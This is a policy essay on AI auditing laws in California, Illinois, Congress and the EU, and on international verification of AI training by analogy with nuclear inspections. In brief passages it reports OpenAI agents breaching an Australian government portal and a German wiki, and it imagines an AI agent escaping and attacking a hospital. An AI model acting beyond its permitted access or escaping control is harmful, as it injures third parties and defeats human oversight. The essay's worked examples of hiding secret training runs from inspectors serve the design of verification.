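State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 originally offered developers a large reward for accepting outside checks, but the final version offered a very small one. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored the bill. Under the March 2025 version, the attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be an affirmative defence, so a careless company could still win the case unless its misconduct was intentional.

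The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis for an April hearing, uses a hypothetical case to show how far the bill's protection from liability would extend. A company buys a certified application for its self-driving vehicles, notices serious safety problems, and puts the vehicles on the road anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. The family could not hold either the company or the application's developer liable, and the certifier's worst penalty would be losing its designation.

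McNerney then changed the bill several times:

| Version | What a certificate or audit would do in court |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeat a claim for injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | Make the court presume that the developer took due care, until it sees evidence to the contrary |
| January 2026 | No presumption; a new state commission would designate verifiers |
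| June 2026 | No special effect; the commission would write a minimum standard and an advanced one |
| Enacted in September 2026 | Count as "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a claim that AI caused harm |

Under the amendments of April 2025, the pedestrian's family could have sued the vehicle company as usual, because only the developer kept any protection. The family could also have overcome the presumption in the developer's favour, for instance with records of failed tests. Under the enacted law, the developer can show the court that it had an audit, and the court decides how much weight to give it.

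This probably changes little, because courts could already consider whether a company followed industry standards, as the Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the original shield, pointed out. An audit could also hurt the developer, since the family could use an auditor's ignored warning about a fault as evidence of carelessness, much as California is using OpenAI's own reports in its lawsuit.

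### What California enacted

California's enacted law, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), regulates AI auditors but does not require developers to have an audit to operate in the state. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that have shown they can assess the risks of an AI system. The agency must also decide when to suspend or remove them, for example over conflicts of interest or false statements in an audit report.

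These verifiers may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result. A verifier could still assess a developer leniently to be hired again, as in Gujarat. SB 813 requires the agency to consider whether a verifier manages such conflicts, so the agency could, for example, limit how many years a verifier may work for one developer.

The companion law creates a public register of AI auditors, which the agency must open by 1 January 2029. From that date, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of a company's compliance with state AI law. Auditors may not have financial or business ties that would be expected to impair their independence. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

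An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted version bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer could therefore audit it leniently and apply soon after the audit ends, unless the agency treats that hope as a conflict of interest.

Neither law gives the state much new information about developers. A verifier must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report, but the report covers the verifier's own methods, governance and funding. The audit results go to the company that ordered the audit. Unless the agency asks verifiers to list the audits they have started, a developer with a bad result can stay silent, which is the problem Dye described.

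### Whether to protect developers that pass

The argument for a liability shield is strongest in a voluntary scheme, because a company needs a reason to open its files to auditors. Suppose a developer expects to pay $20 million a year in injury claims, and a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million, roughly what Brundage and colleagues estimated. A shield that removed half of those claims would save the developer $10 million a year, so the developer would probably volunteer for the audit without any threat from the state. SB 813 as enacted offers nothing comparable.

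A group of academics and civil society experts supported the 2025 version for a different reason. They argued that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies to regulate, and that independent experts could set strong standards while still answering to the government.

The main danger is that a weak certificate would block valid claims. In the first section's example, where 40% of developers were careless, a third of those that passed the lenient audit would be careless, compared with about an eighth of those that passed the strict one. With a full shield, people harmed by those developers' negligence would lose their claims whichever audit was used. A regulator that later learns an audit was lenient can revise its opinion, but the injured person would already have lost the case.

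A shield could also make audits more lenient. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that certifiers competing for business would have an incentive to lower their standards. A certified developer would have less reason to keep looking for new dangers. Even its customers might prefer not to look, because a company that knew about a danger would find it harder to deny causing the resulting harm on purpose.

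Two trade groups that represent technology companies, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, also opposed the 2025 bill despite its shield, partly because the bill kept industry out of the certifying bodies. The Chamber also complained that terms such as "heightened care" had no clear meaning.

On balance, the legislature was right to drop the full defence while nobody knows how often a careless developer would pass an audit. The April 2025 presumption was a more reasonable compromise because injured people could rebut it.

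A government can also offer rewards at its own expense. California could copy the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy and reduce state penalties for developers that report their own violations. Injured people would still be free to sue. The state could also buy only from developers that have passed an audit. The committee suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of a reward.

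### Compulsory audits in Illinois and in Congress

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in spring 2026. The bill requires audits of large developers, which are due to begin in 2028. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), as of 1 July Governor JB Pritzker had signalled that he would sign the Illinois bill, and OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly supported it.

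A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it. Each year it must hire an outside auditor to check whether it has substantially complied with the law. The auditor must describe material breaches, assess the company's internal controls, and disclose conflicts of interest. At the end of 2025, officials mostly lacked this kind of evidence about a company, as opposed to a single model.

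The developer writes much of what the auditor will check. A company can pass an audit more easily if it promises only "appropriate" tests than if it promises to test every model for a particular ability before release. The chemical industry's Responsible Care codes had the same weakness.

The federal FRONTIER Act would require two separate checks. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. In September it was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

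The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would first require a yearly compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, so a company could not write one that promises almost nothing. The auditor and the developer could not hold a financial interest in each other. The auditor would get access to unredacted records, but the developer could require auditors to read them on its premises and could restrict note-taking.

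The developer would be legally required to follow its own framework, and each day of a violation would count separately. If an auditor found that a company had skipped a promised safeguard for 90 days, the maximum fine would be $90 million. The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who had joined the scheme, could also ask a court to order the company to comply.

The second check would apply only to the largest developers. A federally licensed verifier would assess whether a developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, both for models it uses internally and for those it releases. The verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time so that the developer has less chance to ask for gentler wording.

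Commerce would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give verifiers an incentive to report problems, an incentive that the auditors in Gujarat lacked under the old system.

It may also encourage verifiers to protect themselves by listing every weakness they can imagine. An official who receives a report with 200 warnings learns little about which are serious. Commerce could discourage this by requiring verifiers to rank their findings and checking afterwards whether the highest-ranked ones mattered most.

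The bill would let the developer remove trade secrets and security details from its published audit report, but the developer would have to explain the removals and send an unredacted copy to Commerce, which has the supervisory role. The attorney general, who can sue, would receive the redacted version. Judging by METR's reviews, the removed passages could contain much of the evidence.

Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, proposed that evaluators be free to publish criticism of a developer's report and conduct, as long as they did not disclose confidential information. It also suggested government or pooled funding. Under the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit, by contrast, the developer pays the auditor and publishes the report itself.

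Developers would also have to tell Commerce about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model, generally within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. Officials could compare these reports with what auditors find in a company's records, which would help them notice if a company was reporting only its minor failures.

The bill has support from organisations that would be affected by it. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed compulsory outside reviews. Fathom (2026) also praised the bill, but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Fathom has an interest in the outcome, since it had hoped to become a certifier under the original SB 813, but its criticism is a good one because the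 main benefit of an audit is finding a problem while there is time to fix it.

### A voluntary accord and a regulator with its own powers

The White House accord contains some of the same provisions but is not legally binding. A signatory that dismissed its auditor would break its promise to the president without breaking the law. It could still suffer consequences, because the same administration awards defence contracts and can impose export controls. Anthropic and OpenAI have linked their embedded evaluators to the accord, but a signature alone is little evidence that a developer will keep its commitments.

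The EU AI Act depends much less on private auditors. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, and request access to the model, including its source code. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. CAISI and UK AISI have no comparable powers.

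The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, belongs in this category.

Developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. The code's safety chapter asks signatories to arrange outside evaluations of models with systemic risk, with some exceptions for models similar to ones already known to be safe. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add an incentive to follow the code, because companies that don't can expect more requests for information and access. For companies that do, the Commission will concentrate on whether they keep to it.

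This is the closest any of these measures comes to a promise of lighter inspection. It resembles the reduced scrutiny that Toffel and Short found in American environmental regulation. But a developer earns the lighter treatment by following the whole code, and a good outside evaluation is only part of that.

### Too few auditors

As of December 2026, no auditor held a California designation under SB 813. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Senator McNerney, and the agency then has a year to write the criteria. California's register of auditors does not have to open until 2029, a year after the Illinois audits are due to start. Verifiers will have no federal licence unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act.

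Probably only a few organisations could do the work without an official title. Fathom told California lawmakers in 2025 that only a handful had the necessary expertise, and counted itself among them. The Chamber of Commerce and three other trade groups later called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They were opposing AB 1405, so they had a reason to exaggerate, but Brundage and colleagues, who have the opposite incentive, reached much the same conclusion.

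The shortage has become an argument against requiring audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists several bills that included audit requirements, among them an early version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI. None had become law with the requirement intact. The committee thought the main obstacle was that there was no framework for deciding who could audit and by what standards.

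When California started to build that framework, BSA, a software industry group, called it premature because the state had no general requirement for companies to have audits. Each objection is reasonable alone, but a legislature that accepted both would never start. California began with rules for auditors, and Illinois began with a duty to have audits. The Illinois approach probably creates auditors faster, because an audit firm can hire staff if it knows that customers will need audits in 2028.

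Federal risk assessments may not require many people. Suppose five developers each needed two assessments a year, and each assessment took 24 person-months, like Apollo's planned work at OpenAI. That comes to 240 person-months a year, or 20 people working full-time. Apollo is testing only four claims, so a full assessment might take five times as much work, which would require 100 people.

Finding 100 people who understand frontier models and have no stake in the industry would be harder. The think tank FAI expects the FRONTIER Act to attract engineers who used to work at major AI companies, along with insurance specialists and staff from government safety institutes. The engineers would know where to look for problems, but many presumably own shares in their former employers. Commerce would have to decide whether they could audit a competitor while holding those shares, or would have to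 sell them before working as verifiers at all.

A shortage of auditors could also postpone the checks. The FRONTIER Act's risk assessments would not begin until a year after Commerce had licensed a verifier with capacity for a client. If no verifier qualified, they would never begin. The EU code has a similar exception for developers that search early for a qualified outside evaluator and cannot find one. Both exceptions are sensible, since developers cannot hire auditors when none are available, but they give developers little reason to help new auditors get established.

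### No agreed standard to pass

Even if there were enough auditors, they would need standards to audit against. Illinois asks them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Professional bodies and regulators developed such standards for accounting over decades. Several have been proposed for frontier AI auditing, including the assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues, but the field doesn't generally accept any of them.

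The June 2026 version of California's SB 813 would have made a commission write the standards. The Chamber of Commerce objected that the commission's seven members could not have the expertise to write them for fields as different as healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. The enacted law dropped the commission and both levels of standard. It directs the agency to consider existing standards and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Until the agency identifies a standard, a developer cannot know which audit SB 813 would make relevant in court.

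The FRONTIER Act sets a standard for passing its risk assessments, but auditors would struggle to apply it. A developer's safeguards must be adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model brings benefits of $50 billion a year and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If another verifier put the chance at 10%, the expected loss would be $100 billion and the same model would fail.

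Nobody can currently measure that chance well enough to say which verifier is right. The calculation also makes it easier for a very profitable model to pass, even if the people who benefit are not the ones exposed to the danger. Commerce could make the test more consistent by setting a maximum acceptable probability for each kind of disaster, as regulators do for some other hazards, although verifiers would still have to estimate whether a model was below it.

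## Verification shared among governments

Laws on AI audits mostly require disclosure to officials in one country, but a developer's mistakes can harm people in other countries, as when OpenAI's agents breached Australia's Medicare portal.

A foreign government might ask the developer's home government for reassurance, but the home government has its own interests. It may buy the developer's models for its military or want its companies to stay ahead of foreign ones. If its tests reveal a new way to attack software, it may prefer to keep the method to itself. Even close allies can't count on being told everything. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British institute until US authorities had tested them. Checks that American companies make on one another don't solve this problem, because they all answer to the same government.

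Joint verification would let the foreign government send its own inspectors, or take its own measurements, and reach its own conclusion. Governments have done this with nuclear material for decades, with mixed results.

### South Africa opens its records

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites around the world. South Africa signed an inspection agreement with it on 16 September 1991 and declared all its nuclear material six weeks later.

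The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how inspectors checked South Africa's declaration. South Africa first offered the operating records of a disused pilot plant for enriching uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235, the kind used in bombs. When the inspectors said this was not enough, South Africa added the accounts of a second plant, records of imports, and the pilot plant's electricity consumption since 1980. Many of the records went back to the mid-1970s, although the rules required South Africa to keep them for only five years.

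The inspectors used these records to calculate a balance for each plant:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted leftovers + losses.

If somebody had secretly removed enriched uranium, the amounts on the right would fall short. The inspectors found apparent discrepancies at both plants, but these may have arisen innocently, because the managers thought depleted uranium had little financial value and had never measured it carefully. After four more visits and a review of thousands of records, the inspectors substantially reduced the discrepancy at the pilot plant, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). They also estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, and the estimate was consistent with the declaration.

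In September 1992 the team reported "no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete. Six months later President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built and dismantled nuclear weapons. The country had completed six weapons and begun a seventh before stopping in November 1989. Workers had melted down the last of the weapons' uranium and returned it to the civilian stockpile ten days before the inspection agreement took effect.

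The 1992 finding about the inventory therefore seems to have been correct, even though the report does not mention any weapons. The inspectors had visited a military site in the Kalahari Desert, where they saw a metal building that the air force said it used as a store and workshop. They found no evidence of nuclear tests there. South Africa had dug two shafts at that site in the 1970s to test nuclear devices, but its later account of the programme includes no test. The weapons workshops stood about 15 kilometres from the nuclear complex the inspectors searched, and they are not on the 1992 list of places visited.

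After the announcement, South Africa let the inspectors and a group of weapons experts visit every facility they asked to see. They traced the highly enriched uranium from the weapons back to the civilian stockpile and compared identification numbers on surviving components with the weapons' log books. The evidence still had gaps because South Africa had destroyed most of the classified documents by the day before the announcement and had kept no record of the natural and depleted uranium it used in experimental devices.

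Three of the officials involved, von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, later wrote that the work had taken considerable resources and close cooperation from the South Africans. South Africa wanted to be believed and gave inspectors more than the agreement required. A government that only wanted to satisfy the rules could have destroyed its older production records, leaving inspectors with much less evidence.

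### Iraq and the limits of a declaration

Iraq had also accepted IAEA inspections, and inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material at its declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Their earlier checks could not have revealed it because they covered only what Iraq had declared.

Inspectors distinguish between a declaration that is correct, meaning everything in it is accurate, and one that is complete, meaning nothing is missing. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a video series from a US national laboratory, traces how cases in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea led to the Additional Protocol. This agreement gives the IAEA more information and lets inspectors visit places a country has not declared as nuclear sites.

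Completeness is harder to establish because inspectors can only fail to find something. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a country has a secret site, and that inspectors would find such a site 60% of the time. If they find nothing, the official should lower the estimate to about 9%:

(0.20 × 0.40) ÷ (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80) ≈ 0.09.

A second search would further lower the probability that something remains hidden only if it had a real chance of finding what the first one missed. Revisiting the same declared buildings would do very little.

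### What a country could declare about AI

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, which gives inspectors something physical to measure, much as uranium does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists three things to verify: where the computing power is, whether known computing power is being used for a large training run, and whether a model's test results are authentic. A country could make a declaration about each.

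| Declaration | How inspectors could check it | Tools that exist today | What engineers still have to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many AI chips there are, and where | Count them, and compare serial numbers with the makers' sales records | Site visits, sales records, satellite images, electricity bills | Chips that report their own location in a way the owner can't fake |
| How much computing a training run used | Rerun random parts of it, and compare the total with the power consumed | Power meters, saved copies of the model | Computers for the reruns that both sides trust, and logs that nobody can alter unnoticed |
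| How a model performed in a test | Repeat the test on a model with the same digital fingerprint | Ordinary testing, if the developer gives access | A way to show that the tested model is the one in use without revealing its weights |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification. One is built into the chips. Two rely on external devices that oversee the chips, and one of these layers uses sensors such as power meters. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies.

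The proposal treats correctness and completeness separately, as nuclear inspectors do. Inspectors would first check that declarations of how the chips were used were accurate (correctness), then look for undeclared uses (completeness). Undeclared use could take place in a known data centre, in a hidden one, or on a large number of chips scattered across many places. Power meters in known data centres can't detect a hidden one, so the human layers matter most for completeness. A hidden data centre needs electricity, builders and engineers, and any of the people involved might reveal it.

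The layers of verification add most when they fail for different reasons. If three of them each had a 40% chance of revealing a hidden data centre, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 78%. But their failures may well be related, because a government that is good at hiding a building is probably also good at frightening the people who work there out of reporting it.

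When Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, their highest assurance level, at which auditors could rule out significant deception, was not yet technically feasible.

### Checking a training run against chip-hours

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model with 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) on 30 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Engineers commonly estimate the computing needed for such a run as six operations per parameter per token:

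6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

The developer says it used chips that can perform up to 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and the developer says its chips averaged 40% of their maximum. At that rate, one chip would perform 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour, so the run needed about 62.5 million chip-hours.

Inspectors visit the data centre, count 50,000 chips, and confirm that the developer had them for 60 days. That makes 72 million chip-hours, which leaves 9.5 million unexplained. Some chips may have been broken or idle. But at the same efficiency, 9.5 million chip-hours would be enough for a second, secret run of about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

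Electricity use provides a second check, as it did in South Africa. Suppose each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, uses 1.4 kilowatts when busy and 0.4 kilowatts when idle. The data centre should have consumed about 91 gigawatt-hours if the spare chip-hours were idle and about 101 if they went into a secret run, a difference that a meter nobody had tampered with would easily show.

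A careful cheat would hide the secret run inside the declared one by understating how efficiently the chips ran. If they actually averaged 45% of their maximum, the declared run needed only 55.6 million chip-hours. The developer could use the other 6.9 million for a secret run of about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and the meter would show nothing unusual because the chips were expected to be busy then. The claimed efficiency, like the depleted uranium in South Africa, is a large and poorly measured item that could hide a small diversion.

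Inspectors could measure the efficiency by repeating parts of the training. During the run, the developer saves 10,000 copies of the model at regular intervals and gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each, so that it cannot alter them later. The inspectors pick a saved copy at random, run the declared code on the declared data until the next save, and see whether they get nearly the same model. They also see how long it takes. If the developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, rerunning 60 of them would give inspectors a 95% chance of hitting at least one:

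1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

This would take 375,000 chip-hours, or about 16 days on 1,000 chips. Even without cheating, two runs can differ slightly because chips round numbers in different orders. Inspectors would therefore have to allow a small mismatch, which a cheat could try to exploit.

A successful check would show a foreign government that the developer had accurately reported the size of its training run. It would reveal very little about whether the developer was careful, since a reckless company can also report its chip-hours accurately. The government would still need evaluations of the model and have to ask about chips the inspectors never saw.

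To answer that question, inspectors could compare the number of chips sold to buyers in a whole country with the number they can find there. If chipmakers had sold a million chips and inspectors could find only 940,000, the missing 60,000 would be more than the data centre in this example needed. The missing chips could be broken, resold or still in a warehouse. Inspectors would also need records from chip factories in both the United States and China, because China is trying to build its own supply.

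Knowing where a chip is also doesn't show who is using it, because a company can rent computing power in another country. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. To identify users, an inspector would need the data centre's customer records as well as its chip count.

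### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

A developer that let foreign inspectors rerun its training would give them its code, data and model, all of which would be valuable to a competitor or a hostile intelligence agency. The reruns would therefore have to happen on isolated computers. The inspectors would choose which intervals to check, and they would learn only whether the results matched and how long the work took.

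Both sides would need to trust that machine. The developer's country would worry that it leaked secrets, and the inspectors' country would worry that somebody had rigged it to report a match every time. The two countries could buy the parts together, pick some at random to take apart, and keep the rest under joint guard. But a chip is much harder to examine than a uranium sample, and a hidden flaw in its design could defeat the arrangement.

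AI systems could also read secret documents for the inspectors and report only a summary, a technique Brundage and colleagues suggest for audits. AI analysts made mistakes in the Hugging Face investigation, which is a reason for caution. In a joint inspection, the two governments would also have to agree on whose model to use.

Nuclear inspectors dealt with secrecy in simpler ways. South Africa refused to name the countries that had sold it some of its uranium, so the inspectors did without the shipping documents. They also advised South Africa to destroy the remaining weapons records after three months, which left time to clear up any questions. AI inspectors could agree to delete saved copies of a model after checking them, but they could not re-examine those copies if doubts arose later.

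### Britain and America test the same products

Governments have so far cooperated more on testing models than on verifying how developers train them. In 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent for security flaws, while UK AISI tested its biological safeguards. If two institutes tested the same thing separately, a third country would have more reason to trust the findings. But OpenAI gave both institutes access voluntarily, and nobody checked whether it had shown them everything relevant.

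### The dialogue between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China included a dialogue on AI in their trade talks for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier, led the two sides.

The governments then announced, in almost identical words, that they would "exchange views on risks and benefits" and establish a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and China calls it AI. Neither quoted passage provides for inspection.

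An incident channel can be useful even without inspections. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese hospital, the United States would want China to know that it was an accident, and China would want to know how to stop it. Both sides would gain from a truthful warning, so each would have some reason to believe the other. However, silence from a rival government would be as hard to interpret as silence from a developer.

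The channel also depends on what companies tell their own governments. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on what is serious enough to pass on. He thinks an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. OpenAI's agents did something similar on a German wiki, and OpenAI decided this was not a security incident. The FRONTIER Act would create a reporting duty in the United States, but Congress had not passed it.

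In November Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported. This could lead to common tests that each country could run on its own models, but exchanging methods would not by itself let either country check the other's results.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent later said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would be very hard because an inspector would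 have to watch how the other side's armed forces make decisions, so the promise is weak evidence of what either government will do.

The next session of the US-China AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Three days before, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two governments should discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That is a sensible next topic because inspectors cannot verify compliance until there is a rule.

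The slowdown in AI development that Dario Amodei urged in September would need verification most of all. The US government is unlikely to hold back American companies if it can't tell whether Chinese ones are also slowing down, and China has the same problem with American companies. But Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", so a lack of verification tools is not the only obstacle.

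### Spies, hidden chips and cheaper training

One objection to joint verification is that inspectors might be spies. Isolated computers and restricted answers would reduce what inspectors could learn, but the visits themselves would still reveal where the data centres are and how well they are guarded. The politics are also difficult. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Neither government is likely to open its most advanced laboratories first, but they could begin with something less sensitive, such as comparing power readings from a few older data centres, and test the equipment before relying on it.

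Another objection is that a country could hide enough chips to break an agreement, and Iraq shows that this is a serious worry. In the example above, a data centre with 50,000 chips would draw about 70 megawatts, which is hard to conceal from satellites and electricity companies. But a country could divide the chips among 50 ordinary-looking buildings, each drawing 1.4 megawatts. Training across many sites is slower and needs fast connections between them, so verification would make cheating more expensive and riskier, but not impossible. Whether that is enough depends on how much a country would gain by cheating, which could be a lot if a small lead in AI brought a decisive military advantage.

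The objection I find hardest to answer on technical grounds is that training keeps getting cheaper.

If better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, then after four years a developer could match the 50,000-chip run with about 620 chips in the same 60 days. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller runs, and eventually for equipment that fits in a few rooms. Inspections would still work for the largest runs, where new and poorly understood abilities are likely to appear first. They could give governments several years to prepare before smaller runs could produce the same abilities, but they could not keep those abilities scarce permanently.
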